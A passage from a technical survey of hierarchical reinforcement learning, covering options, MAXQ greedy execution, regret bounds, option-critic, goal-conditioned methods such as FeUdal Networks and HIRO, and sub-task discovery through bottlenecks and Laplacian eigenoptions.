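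An agent that learns by trial and error faces a different problem, because options also change where it goes before it has learned anything. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this on the 104-cell, four-room grid that Sutton and colleagues had used. The agent starts in the upper left room, and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal near the lower right corner. Moves go in the intended direction 80% of the time. Each of the four options takes the agent to one of the doorways from anywhere in the grid. Jong and colleagues averaged every learning curve over 50 runs.

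The agent that had all four options from the start, with perfect policies for them, did worst, well behind flat Q-learning. All its estimates begin at zero, so it acts at random until it first finds the goal, and every option it picks puts it back in a doorway at least five steps from the goal. If it picks evenly among four moves and four options, its chance of making five moves in a row is 1 in 32, and those moves must also go the right way.

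Jong and colleagues then changed when and where the options were available:

| Available to the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Options added after 20 episodes | Same as flat Q-learning until then, followed by rapid improvement to the best policy |
| Options from the start, except in the goal's room | Faster than flat Q-learning |
| Options only outside the goal's room, and primitive actions only inside it | Very fast learning |
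| Options only outside the goal's room, and both inside it | The same poor exploration as with options everywhere |

The agent in the third row has much less to learn, because it makes decisions only in the doorways and the last room. But the designer has to know which room contains the goal. If the goal moved to the middle of another room, this agent could not reliably stop there.

Agents are commonly given optimistic initial estimates to prevent aimless wandering, because every untried action then looks attractive until the agent has tested it. In Jong and colleagues' experiments, optimistic estimates removed the harm that options did, along with any benefit. One agent had an option that followed the best route to the goal from every cell, but it learned no faster than flat Q-learning because it still had to try every other action often enough to find out that it was worse. Hauskrecht and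 colleagues had found that optimistic values slowed planning with extra macro-actions, but they measured computation, whereas Jong and colleagues measured experience.

Jong and colleagues also question some earlier evidence for options. Several methods for discovering options learn each new option's policy by replaying stored experience. When Jong and colleagues gave a flat learner the same amount of replay, it improved just as much as the agent with options. A fair test of discovered options therefore has to compare them with a flat learner that gets the same amount of replay.

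### Choosing again at every step

The agent can also learn with the hierarchy and then stop following it. Under greedy execution, also called non-hierarchical execution, the agent chooses again at every time step instead of waiting for the current sub-task to end. It searches all the paths from Root down to a primitive action, adds up the stored values along each and takes the primitive action at the end of the best path. Dietterich credits the idea to Kaelbling's work on the landmark grid and extends it to every level of a MAXQ hierarchy. Sutton and colleagues developed a similar method, in which the agent interrupts an option when another has become better.

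Dietterich proves that greedy execution never makes a policy worse, provided the stored values are correct. For every state *s*,

$$V^{\pi}(s)\le V^{hg}(s)\le V^{hg*}(s)$$

Here V^π is the value of the original hierarchical policy π. V^hg is the value of the best path the search finds, assuming the agent returns to π afterwards. It can't be lower than V^π, because the search also considers π's own path. V^hg* is the value the agent gets by searching again at every step. Each new search does at least as well as returning to π, so V^hg* is at least as high as V^hg.

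The two values may also be equal, even when π is a poor policy. Greedy execution would not help in the two-room maze. In the left-hand room, Exit is the only subtask Root can usefully call, so Root's estimate of the reward after Exit is the same whichever move the robot considers. The shortest way out of the room therefore still looks best.

An agent that knows the environment's transition probabilities can instead compare the full values of the states that each primitive action leads to. This is guaranteed to improve any policy that isn't already optimal. Dietterich still expects greedy execution to work better in general, because changing one choice near the top of the hierarchy can change a long stretch of behaviour.

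Greedy execution needs accurate values in states that the agent never visits while it obeys the hierarchy. In the taxi task, for example, Put usually starts on the square where the passenger got in and tries Putdown only there or at the end of a drive. The agent therefore learns little about Putdown on other squares, and an abrupt switch to greedy execution after training gives bad results. Dietterich instead makes the switch gradually, by having the agent return control to Root after a set number of primitive actions and reducing that number to one during training. An observer can then no longer follow the trained agent's behavior as a sequence of completed sub-tasks.

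Dietterich tested this on a version of the taxi task that he designed so that no hierarchical policy would be optimal. In this Fickle Taxi task, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1 each. Once the taxi has picked up the passenger and moved one square away, the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3. By then, a taxi that follows the hierarchy has already called Navigate with the old destination, and it must drive there before it can call Navigate with the new one.

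He compared four learners, tuning the settings of each separately and averaging the results over 100 training trials:

- Flat Q-learning reached the level of the hierarchically optimal policy after about 80,000 steps, and then went on to the optimal policy.
- MAXQ-Q without state abstraction started better than flat Q-learning but took longer to converge.
- MAXQ-Q with state abstraction reached the hierarchically optimal level after about 40,000 steps and could not improve further.
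- MAXQ-Q with state abstraction and greedy execution reached that level sooner still, and went on to the optimal policy.

All three MAXQ learners did better than flat Q-learning at the start because the hierarchy kept them from attempting pickups and putdowns when these actions made no sense. The fourth learner's performance dropped as execution became greedier and the agent had to learn values in unfamiliar states, but it recovered quickly.

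This result favours greedy execution partly because the obstacle was so simple. The taxi only had to drop an outdated target, and the hierarchy already contained the sub-task it needed next. On the landmark grid, greedy execution saved about one move per trip on average, but flat Q-learning still ended up about one move better because of the detours between landmarks. In one of Dietterich's examples, the route from landmark to landmark takes 18 moves, and the shortest path takes 10.

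### When a supplied hierarchy provably speeds learning

Two theoretical papers give conditions under which a hierarchy is sure to help, in terms of regret: the reward an agent loses, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, analyse an agent with a fixed set of options. The agent keeps a range of plausible values for each option's reward, duration and outcome, and plans as if the most favourable combination were true. After *n* options, which together took *T_n* time steps, its regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

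$$\bigl(D_O\sqrt{S_O}+C\bigr)R\sqrt{S_O\,K_O\,n\log(n/\delta)}\;+\;T_n\,(\rho^{*}-\rho^{*}_{O})$$

- S_O is the number of states where options can start or end, and K_O is the number of options.
- D_O is the diameter: the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, by the fastest policy available.
- R is the largest average reward per step, and C grows with the length and variability of the options.
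- ρ* and ρ*_O are the best average rewards per step that primitive actions and options can achieve.

The term before the plus sign is the reward lost while learning. It grows with the square root of *n*, so the average loss per step shrinks over time. The other term is the reward lost because the options rule out the best policy, and this loss per step never shrinks. If it is 0.01 per step, the agent loses 10,000 over a million steps, however well it has learned to use the options.

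For a flat learner of the same type, the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps instead of the number of options. If the options last five steps on average, the agent makes a fifth as many decisions, which cuts the bound by a factor of about 2.2 if nothing else changes. Fruit and Lazaric show that options improve the bound if the following conditions hold:

- The best policy that uses options is as good as the best flat policy.
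- There are no more options than primitive actions.
- Every option has a maximum length, T_max.
- The options are long enough to make up for any increase in the diameter:

$$\frac{D_O\sqrt{S}+T_{\max}}{D\sqrt{S\,\tau_{\min}}}\le 1$$

S and D are the number of states and the diameter with primitive actions, and τ_min is the shortest expected length of any option. If the diameter stays the same and T_max is at most D√S, options that last more than four steps on average are enough.

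One example is a *d*-by-*d* grid where each of four options repeats one move up to *m* times and can stop after any step. The best *m* is about √d, and the advantage over primitive actions grows with the size of the grid. In simulations, regret fell as *m* rose from 1, then climbed until it exceeded that of the flat learner.

Options that always move exactly *m* steps are much worse, even though they can reach the target as quickly as primitive actions. The agent may be unable to get from one square to its neighbour without first reaching the target, which sends it to a random square. The diameter grows by a factor of 1 + m², and no choice of *m* satisfies the condition. A set of options can therefore include the best policy and still make it slow to find. These results compare upper bounds on regret, which is weaker evidence than comparing the regrets directly. For options with no maximum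 length, the bound is eventually worse than the flat learner's, and Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether that is a real weakness or an artefact of the proof.

In Fruit and Lazaric's analysis, the saving comes from making fewer decisions. Wen and colleagues study what an agent saves when parts of the environment repeat. They divide the states into regions, each with its own exits, and treat two regions as equivalent if they have the same rewards and transition probabilities. The agent knows the regions in advance and which ones are equivalent, but has to learn what happens inside them. Before each episode it draws one possible environment at random, in proportion to how plausible its experience makes it, and follows the best policy for that environment. If planning is exact, the bounds on regret after *T* episodes are, leaving out logarithmic factors,

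$$\text{flat: } H^{3/2}\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T}\qquad\qquad \text{hierarchical: } H^{3/2}\,M\sqrt{K\,|A|\,T}$$

H is the expected length of an episode, |S| the number of states, |A| the number of primitive actions, M the number of states in the largest region, including its exits, and K the number of different kinds of region. In an invented building with 100 rooms of 20 squares each, two exits per room and four types of room, the flat bound contains the factor |S| = 2,000, and the hierarchical bound contains M√K = 22 × √4 = 44. The hierarchical factor is smaller because what the agent learns in one room applies to all others of the same type, and because the agent knows that no move can take it further than the room's exits.

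The agent relies heavily on the designer's knowledge, since it never has to find the rooms or check that two of them are alike. Wen and colleagues say that most of their results extend to regions that are similar but not identical, but they leave the details to later work.

Planning with one policy per combination of guessed exit values is faster, but can add a loss of up to Δ|E| per episode, where |E| is the total number of exit states and Δ measures how far the prepared policies fall short of the best policy for any exit values. As with Fruit and Lazaric's options, this loss recurs in every episode, so an agent that runs long enough will lose more to it than it saved by learning quickly.

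Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, study deterministic environments with sparse rewards. They find that options help less when solutions are hard to compress, meaning they share few repeated patterns that an option could capture. They also find that options help exploration more than they help an agent learn from existing experience, and that inflexible options, such as fixed sequences of actions, may make learning worse.

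## Learning sub-tasks from the reward

A fixed hierarchy may limit how well an agent can perform. An agent that changes its own sub-tasks to earn more reward can in principle avoid this limit. The two main approaches are option-critic, which adjusts a small set of options to suit the task, and goal-conditioned hierarchies, which learn both the goals and how to reach them. Both have solved hard tasks, but it has been difficult to show that the hierarchy was the reason.

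### How option-critic learns

Bacon and colleagues write the policy π_o and the termination function β_o of each option *o* as formulas with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Any option can start in any state. The formulas do nothing useful at the start of training, but after each step the agent shifts the parameters slightly along the gradient, the direction that should raise its expected total reward.

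To find it, the agent estimates two values. Q(s, o) is the value of running option *o* in state *s*, and V(s) is the value of letting the high-level policy choose afresh there. An agent that arrives in s′ with *o* running stops with probability β_o(s′), so its arrival is worth

$$U(o,s')=(1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o)+\beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

The value of taking primitive action *a* while *o* is running is then the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the arrival:

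$$Q(s,o,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r+\gamma\,U(o,s')\,\bigr]$$

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the state it leads to, and 𝔼 stands for the average over the possible outcomes.

Write J for the expected discounted reward and θ for the parameters of the option policies. Their gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=\sum_{s,o}w(s,o)\sum_a\frac{\partial\pi_o(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta}\,Q(s,o,a)$$

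The weight w(s, o) is larger for state-option pairs that the agent encounters often and early. The update makes an action more likely when its value is high compared with the alternatives. Since Q(s, o, a) includes the rewards received after the option ends, the update could make an option for leaving Dietterich's left-hand room favor the upper door without any pseudo-rewards.

For the termination parameters, φ, the gradient is

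$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\varphi}=-\sum_{s',o}w(s',o)\,\frac{\partial\beta_o(s')}{\partial\varphi}\,A(s',o),\qquad A(s',o)=Q(s',o)-V(s')$$

The term w counts the states in which the agent arrives with *o* running, and A is the option's advantage, which is how much better it is to continue the option than to choose again. A positive advantage lowers the probability of stopping, and a negative one raises it. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reuses this rule in neural networks made of several specialised parts.

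Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four-room grid. After 1,000 episodes with the goal in the east doorway, they moved the goal to a random cell in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered faster than two flat learners, after learning the original task about as quickly. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. With eight options, it outscored DQN, an early flat deep-learning agent, in three of four Atari games (Asterisk, Seaquest and Zaxxon).

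### Options that shrink, and options that take over

Options learned from the task reward alone tend to shrink until each lasts one step. Suppose that in some state the current option is worth 5 and the only other option is worth 6. A greedy high-level policy would choose the better one, so the state's value V is 6. The current option's advantage is 5 − 6 = −1, and the update raises its probability of stopping. If the agent had been running the better option, the advantage would have been 0 and the update would have changed nothing. Because V is the maximum over all options, including the current one, the advantage is never positive and no update makes an option last longer. Value estimates fluctuate during learning, so an option that looks second best even briefly becomes more likely to stop.

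If the high-level policy explores by picking the worse option 5% of the time, V is 5.95 and the better option has an advantage of 0.05, which only weakly favours continuing. Bacon and colleagues still found that options shrank over time. They had expected this, since primitive actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process and the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer longer behaviour.

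To remedy this, they added a small constant, 0.01 in the Atari experiments, to the advantage. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, interpreted this constant as a deliberation cost, η. They reasoned that choosing an option takes computation, while following one already chosen takes almost none, so the agent should incur this cost whenever it switches. The termination update then uses A + η in place of A. With η = 0.1, the better option in the example has A + η = 0.1 and lasts longer, while the worse one has A + η = −0.9 and still stops. An option only 0.05 below the best would also continue.

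Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, its average cost per step is

$$(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$$

With γ = 0.99, the penalty per step is about 0.11η for an option that continues 90% of the time and η for an option that always stops after one step.

The right size for the cost η depends on the size of the values, which differ between tasks and change during learning. If η is too small, the options still shrink. If it is too large, the agent keeps following an option after a better one has appeared, which pushes it towards the other common collapse, where a single option runs for the whole episode. This collapse can also happen without a large η, because an option's policy may choose any primitive action in any state and so can solve the whole task alone. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with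 Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) illustrates it with a path on which every state belongs to the same option. Either collapse leaves a flat agent with unused components, and Klissarov and colleagues still list a general solution as an open problem.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) replaces the fixed cost with one that depends on the state and the option. The agent learns to predict this cost, which is how much more the current option is worth than the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. In the example, the better option has a cost of 1 and the worse one a cost of 0, so the first lasts longer and the second stops, without anyone having to choose η. If the agent learned the cost by maximising reward, it would always set it to zero, so Ammoura and colleagues train the cost separately to match the gap in value.

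Ammoura and colleagues tested their method on Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball through a maze of obstacles. After 250 episodes they moved the target. Over the next ten episodes, their agent succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed cost. These figures are averages over ten runs in one small domain, and they have not shown that the cost and the values, which depend on each other, converge in general.

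*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) removes the termination function. Its high-level policy picks an option and a duration of 2, 4, 8 or more steps, up to a limit. Apart from discounting, running an option once for eight steps earns the same reward as running it four times for two steps each. Training also includes a bonus for varied choices, so the policy has no reason to settle on short durations, and Henaff and colleagues did not see it do so.

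### What the extra options contribute

Bacon and colleagues' approach became influential partly because agents with more options reached the goal sooner. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) returned to the four-room grid to find out why. Extra options still helped when they forced every option to stop after a single step. With a reward of −1 per move, going from one option to eight cut the expected journey from 963 steps to 117 when the agent learned when to stop each option, and to 123 when options always stopped after one step.

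Liu and Jing traced the benefit of extra options to a fault inside the options. Bacon and colleagues had used settings that multiply every advantage by 250 before it affects the policy. If four actions start out equally likely, an advantage of 0.008 raises one action's probability above 0.7, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it above 0.999. The first action that happens to look good therefore becomes almost certain to be chosen, so the agent stops trying the others and stops learning in that state. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. On the version with a cost per move, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options there were. Extra options helped because they got stuck in different states, so the share of states in which every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

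If this explanation is right, repairing the fault should make extra options unnecessary. Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes on the original reward, copied them, and had one copy take a random action 10% of the time. They then tested both copies without the random actions.

| Number of options | Expected steps, original training | Expected steps, with random actions in training |
|---|---|---|
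| 1 | 307 | 55 |
| 2 | 153 | 67 |
| 4 | 79 | 69 |
| 8 | 56 | 60 |

One repaired option did as well as eight unrepaired ones, which is strong evidence about the benchmark that introduced option-critic. Liu and Jing's broader claim that learned termination contributes nothing fits their data less well. With the original reward, learned termination shortened training episodes by 12% to 24% compared with always stopping when there were two options, but lengthened them by 11% to 37% when there were eight. In their neural-network experiments, which used continuous versions of the same rooms, neither method was consistently better.

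The settings were also unusually extreme. In their Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues already penalised option policies that became too deterministic. However, when Liu and Jing applied a similar fix to their neural networks, one option performed better than two, four or eight.

### Targets instead of a list of options

In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, the designer does not have to hope that distinct options will emerge, because the low-level policy receives a reward for doing what the high level asks. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a neural-network version of Dayan and Hinton's managers. A module called the Manager turns each observation into a point in an internal space that it learns, and issues a goal, which is a direction in that space. A second module, the Worker, chooses the primitive actions. The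 Worker's intrinsic reward measures how well the agent's recent movement matches recent goals:

$$r^{I}_t=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\bigl(s_t-s_{t-i},\;g_{t-i}\bigr)$$

Here s_t is the internal point at time *t*, g_t is the goal, and *c* is the number of steps the Manager looks ahead, which was 10 in the experiments. The cosine is 1 for movement in the goal's direction, 0 for movement at a right angle to it, and −1 for movement in the opposite direction. If the goal points along (1, 0) and the agent has moved by (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions as goals because a Worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point.

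In FeUdal Networks, the Manager learns from the task reward. When the agent collects more reward than expected, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the agent moved over the next *c* steps, and when it collects less, away from it. Vezhnevets and colleagues did not train the whole network at once on the Worker's actions, because the goals would then have become internal signals with no particular meaning. Even so, the goals may still not describe what the Worker goes on to do. The Worker also receives the task reward, whereas Dayan and Hinton hid it from the lower levels. FeUdal Networks scored higher than option-critic on Atari games and clearly beat a flat network with memory on games that need long-term planning, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

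Early in training, however, a learned space carries little information, and so do goals expressed in it. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this in a system called HIRO by stating goals in the environment's own measurements. Every *c* steps the high-level policy outputs a desired change in state, and the low-level policy earns an intrinsic reward for getting close to it:

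$$r_t=-\lVert s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}\rVert$$

Suppose a robot at (2, 3) receives the goal (4, 0), meaning "end up four units east", at (6, 3). If its next step takes it to (3, 3), it is still three units from the target, so the low level gets a reward of −3. A fixed rule then changes the goal to (3, 0) to keep the target at (6, 3). As in Dayan and Hinton's maze, the low level can learn before the agent earns any reward from the task.

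Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on simulated four-legged robots that had to walk through a maze, push a block out of the way, or push a block into a chasm and cross on it. The best policies found in 10 million training steps succeeded 99%, 92% and 66% of the time, averaged over ten runs. A flat agent made almost no progress. A variant with goals like those of FeUdal Networks scored zero on all three tasks, but Nachum and colleagues built it by modifying their own system because the original code was not available.

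### A low-level policy that keeps changing

HIRO and most later systems store experience and learn from it repeatedly, which greatly reduces how much the agent has to practise. In a hierarchy, however, this experience goes out of date. Early in training, the high-level policy may set a goal of four units east and the low-level policy may move the robot one unit north. After a month of simulated practice, the same goal would take the robot four units east, but the stored record still pairs it with the move north. The high-level policy is therefore learning in an environment that seems to change. The low-level policy has a similar problem because its goals change as the high-level policy learns.

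HIRO's solution is to change the goal in the record. For each stored stretch of *c* steps, it considers ten candidate goals: the original, the change in state that really occurred, and eight random ones near that change. It keeps the candidate for which the current low-level policy would most probably have produced the recorded actions:

$$\tilde g=\arg\max_{g}\;-\tfrac12\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i-\pi_{\text{low}}(s_i,g_i)\rVert^2$$

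Here g_i is the candidate after the fixed rule has adjusted it for the robot's movement so far. The high-level policy can then learn from the stumble north as if it had asked for roughly one unit north. HIRO did well on the easier tasks without relabelling, which mattered most when the ant had to move blocks. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the low-level policy first and then freezing it. This worked better than relabelling in a simple apple-gathering task, but worse in the harder tasks, where the ant needs different skills at different stages.

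*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) trains each level as if the levels below were already perfect. If the high level sets state A as the target and the robot ends up in state B after its allotted steps, the training record lists B as the target. A perfect low-level policy given target B would have produced the same result, so the record stays valid as the low level improves. Each such record carries a reward of −1 until the robot reaches the final goal, so the high level learns which targets make for a short route while the low level is still learning to reach them. The method, hierarchical actor-critic, learned three levels at once and outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks.

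The comparison depends on the other parts of each system. Levy and colleagues, for example, also rewrite the final goal in some records, so that the agent sees more successes. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two ways of relabelling within one system on the ant maze, over five runs. Both sped up learning, but HIRO's helped more.

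Two papers from 2026 argue that relabelling solves only part of the problem. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) points out that Levy and colleagues' method works only if the reward does not depend on the route. Two routes to the same place may collect rewards of 1 and 10, and relabelling the goal does not make them equivalent. HIRO can handle such rewards, but when it relabels a goal, the goal that the high level originally chose receives no update.

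The environment responds to a primitive action in the same way whatever goal the agent had. Liu and Jing use this to update the value of any goal from a single recorded step, provided the value also takes into account the primitive action and the number of steps left before the next goal. On the chasm task, after 10 million steps and over five runs, their agent succeeded 32.8% of the time and their own runs of HIRO 9.6%. On the block-pushing task the figures were 14% and 0%, a difference that could be chance. Their HIRO scores are far below the 66% and 92% reported in the original 2018 paper. That paper used the best policy from each run, while Liu and Jing measured success at the last step of an episode. These choices may explain some of the gap, but there is still reason to be careful with any single published score.

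*S3* (2026) argues that relabelling does not fix the underlying problem, and that a target is useful only if the low-level policy can reach it. It therefore rewards the high-level policy for choosing targets that the low-level policy reaches predictably.

### What the designer still sets

These systems learn much of what Dietterich's programmer had to write, but a person still makes several choices before training:

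| System | Set by the designer | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Option-critic | Number of options, and usually a switching cost | Option policies, terminations, choice of option |
| FeUdal Networks | Horizon *c*, directions as the form of goal, weight of the intrinsic reward | The space in which goals are stated, the goals, the actions |
| HIRO | Interval *c*, which measurements count towards a goal, distance as the reward | The goals, the actions |
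| Hierarchical actor-critic | Number of levels, maximum steps per target, states as goals | The targets at each level, the actions |
| Scalable Option Learning, from Henaff and colleagues | Usually a reward for each option, and the list of possible durations | Option policies, choice of option and duration |

The choice of measurements used for goals can matter a great deal. HIRO's goals originally covered all of the ant's positional measurements, including the positions of its joints. In a later study, the same group limited goals to x,y coordinates relative to the ant, which they describe as a naturally good representation for these tasks. This defines progress as moving across the floor, which is most of what the tasks require. They add that a goal-conditioned hierarchy can do well on the tasks without this help.

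The interval *c* works like Dietterich's termination predicates, since it determines when the high level regains control. A fixed interval can interrupt the low-level policy halfway through a useful movement, or leave it pursuing a target that is no longer appropriate.

### Hierarchy or exploration

The flat agents' failure on the ant tasks seemed to show that hierarchy itself was necessary. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, partly following Jong and colleagues' maze experiments. They used four tasks: walking to the end of a U-shaped corridor (AntMaze), pushing an obstacle aside to reach a target (AntPush), and pushing a small block to a target (AntBlock and AntBlockMaze). Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and the results are averages over five independent runs with different random seeds.

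One study compared HIRO, a version of HIRO with extra relabelling, and a set of options that each ran for a fixed number of steps. All three performed far better than the flat agents, which made little progress even when they updated their estimates from the sum of several rewards instead of one (multi-step rewards).

A hierarchy might help an agent gather better experience or learn more from the same experience. Either benefit could come from decisions that last many steps, or from more meaningful actions, such as moving to a location instead of applying a force at the knee. HIRO normally uses an interval of ten steps both for collecting experience and for training its high-level policy, so Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. Training on single steps hurt performance in AntMaze and AntPush, but any longer interval was enough, and lengthening it further did not reliably help.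 Longer intervals during exploration tended to help in every task except AntMaze. Yet an agent that issued a new goal at every step still made some progress, while the flat agents had made almost none.

One experiment tested learning separately from exploration by training a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. The shadow agent chose primitive actions without goals, and 30% of its training data came from the hierarchy's experience and 70% from its own. With three-step rewards, it performed about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse on AntMaze. A flat agent could therefore learn these tasks once another agent had found the useful experience. The meaning of the high-level actions made almost no difference to learning.

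They then gave flat agents two simpler ways to explore:

- **Explore & Exploit** trains one flat agent to earn the task's reward and another to reach randomly drawn goals. Every few steps, the system picks which agent acts, choosing the goal-reacher 20% of the time.
- **Switching Ensemble** trains five flat agents on the task's reward and, every few steps, hands control to one of them at random.

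Neither Explore & Exploit nor Switching Ensemble has a high-level policy. Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchy's performance on every task except AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble matched it on every task except AntPush. Switching agents at every step was almost always worse than letting one agent act for longer.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that exploration explains most of the hierarchy's advantage on these tasks, and that multi-step rewards account for the remaining benefit to training. They also found that HIRO and the two flat methods did worse when their policies shared one neural network instead of having separate ones, though this effect has little to do with choosing sub-tasks.

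However, the exploration methods still use some hierarchical ideas. Explore & Exploit relies on the knowledge that reaching places is a good way to explore, which is also the main knowledge the designer built into HIRO's goals. Switching Ensemble provides cleaner evidence because it has no goals, and it was the one that failed on AntPush.

Nachum and colleagues say that their conclusions apply to a limited set of hierarchical designs and to these tasks. All their hierarchies used a fixed interval, so they did not test learned terminations. They did not examine whether skills transfer between tasks, and suggest that hierarchy may be more useful for transfer. They expect that more complex environments, or tasks with rarer rewards, could benefit from other ways of exploring.

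An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings cannot explore, so any advantage of hierarchy must come from something else. HIQL, a method for this setting, learns a high-level policy that proposes a state some steps ahead and a low-level policy that chooses actions to reach it. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) reports that HIQL and similar methods significantly outperform flat policies at reaching goals from recorded data, and tries to distil the hierarchy into a flat policy. The 2019 conclusion is therefore best read as a finding about agents that collect their own experience.

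The amount of training may matter too. Hierarchical agents have usually trained on millions of steps, and flat ones on billions. Henaff and colleagues removed much of this difference by representing all the options and the high-level policy in one network, which made training at least 35 times faster than with earlier hierarchical methods. On NetHack, a complex dungeon game, their agents trained for 30 billion steps and clearly outperformed flat ones. In most of these experiments, though, a designer largely determined the sub-tasks by supplying a separate reward for each option. The agent learned how to carry out the sub-tasks, when to use them and for how long.

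## Discovering sub-tasks from the structure of the environment

Option-critic and FeUdal Networks use the task's reward to shape their sub-tasks, so they have little to learn from until the agent receives some. The layout of the environment can supply sub-tasks earlier. An agent that wanders through a building without receiving any reward can still record which squares lead to which, and that record shows that the rooms connect only at doorways.

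### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a small group of states that the agent has to pass through to reach a larger region. Examples include a doorway and the moment in a video game when the agent picks up a key that opens the rest of the game. Turning a known bottleneck into an option is easy. In the usual approach, as Klissarov and colleagues describe it, the option can start anywhere and ends at the bottleneck, and the agent gets an intrinsic reward of 1 for reaching it. The methods differ mainly in how they identify bottlenecks.

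McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals*, looked for states that several successful paths share. A state scores high if it lies on paths that reached the goal but not on paths that failed. The agent therefore has to solve the task a few times before it can find any sub-task, so the method does little to help it find the first solution.

Later methods treat the environment as a graph, with a node for each state and an edge wherever one step leads from one state to another. Suppose six states form two triangles, ABC and DEF, joined only by an edge between C and D. Q-Cut picks a start and a goal, say A and F, and looks for the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal would separate them. If all edges have equal weight, that set is just the edge C–D. Another measure, betweenness, counts how often a state lies on the shortest path between two others. C lies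 on the shortest path for six of the ten pairs of other states, and A for none.

Q-Cut needs a graph of the whole environment, which an agent in a large world will never have. In *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2004) instead split a small graph of the agent's most recent experience, so the agent can look for doorways as it explores.

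An agent that has reached a goal can also build options backwards from it. In skill chaining, which Klissarov and colleagues review, the agent learns an option that reaches the goal and estimates the states from which that option usually succeeds. Those states become the target of the next option, and the chain grows until it covers the starting state. Each option then ends where another can begin, which bottleneck methods do not guarantee.

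### Numbering the states smoothly

In *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) give every state a number instead of picking out single states. They choose the numbers to change slowly from one state to the next, and reward the agent for moving to states with higher or lower numbers.

The numbers come from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. A has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring states and a 0 elsewhere, and D has each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers **e**, one per state, that multiplication by L only rescales: L**e** = λ**e**. The scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. For any list of numbers,

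$$\mathbf e^{\top}L\,\mathbf e=\sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)}(e_i-e_j)^2$$

and if **e** is an eigenvector of length 1, this sum equals λ. A small eigenvalue therefore means that neighbouring states have similar numbers.

The smoothest eigenvector has eigenvalue 0 and gives every state the same number, so it contains no information about the layout. Every other eigenvector can be chosen so that its numbers add up to zero, which makes some positive and some negative. Each edge across which the numbers change adds to the sum that measures smoothness. A large change therefore adds least where there are few edges to cross, such as at a doorway between two rooms.

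The two triangles show this exactly. They mirror each other, so the smoothest non-constant eigenvector has the form (a, a, b, −b, −a, −a). The rows of L for states A and C give

$$2a-a-b=\lambda a,\qquad 3b-2a+b=\lambda b$$

From the first equation, b = (1 − λ)a. Substituting this into the second gives λ² − 5λ + 2 = 0, whose smaller solution is

$$\lambda=\frac{5-\sqrt{17}}{2}\approx 0.44$$

With a set to 1, b is about 0.56:

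| State | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −1 | −1 |

The values change by 1.12 across the link and by at most 0.44 along any other edge. The list (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which separates A from B inside one triangle, is also an eigenvector, but its eigenvalue is 3. If the link were missing, the second eigenvalue would be 0, because one triangle could then have the value 1 throughout and the other −1, without the values changing along any edge.

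To make an option, Machado and colleagues define an intrinsic reward as the change in value over a step:

$$r(s,s')=e(s')-e(s)$$

An agent that starts at F earns 0.44 for moving to D, 1.12 for crossing to C and 0.44 for moving on to A. No further move from A gains anything, so the option ends there. In general, an option ends in any state where no action has a positive value, and it can start in any other state. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so reversing the signs of its values gives a second option, which crosses from A's triangle to F's. Machado and colleagues call these eigenoptions. In practice they use a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts for how many neighbours each state has and separates the triangles in the same way.

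Eigenoptions also exist where there are no bottlenecks. In an empty 10-by-10 grid they lead to the corners, and in a maze shaped like the letter I they run along the corridors. Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues rise and fall more often across the grid, so their options tend to be shorter. In the four-room grid the first eigenoptions lead into individual rooms, and only the fifth stops at the entrance to a doorway.

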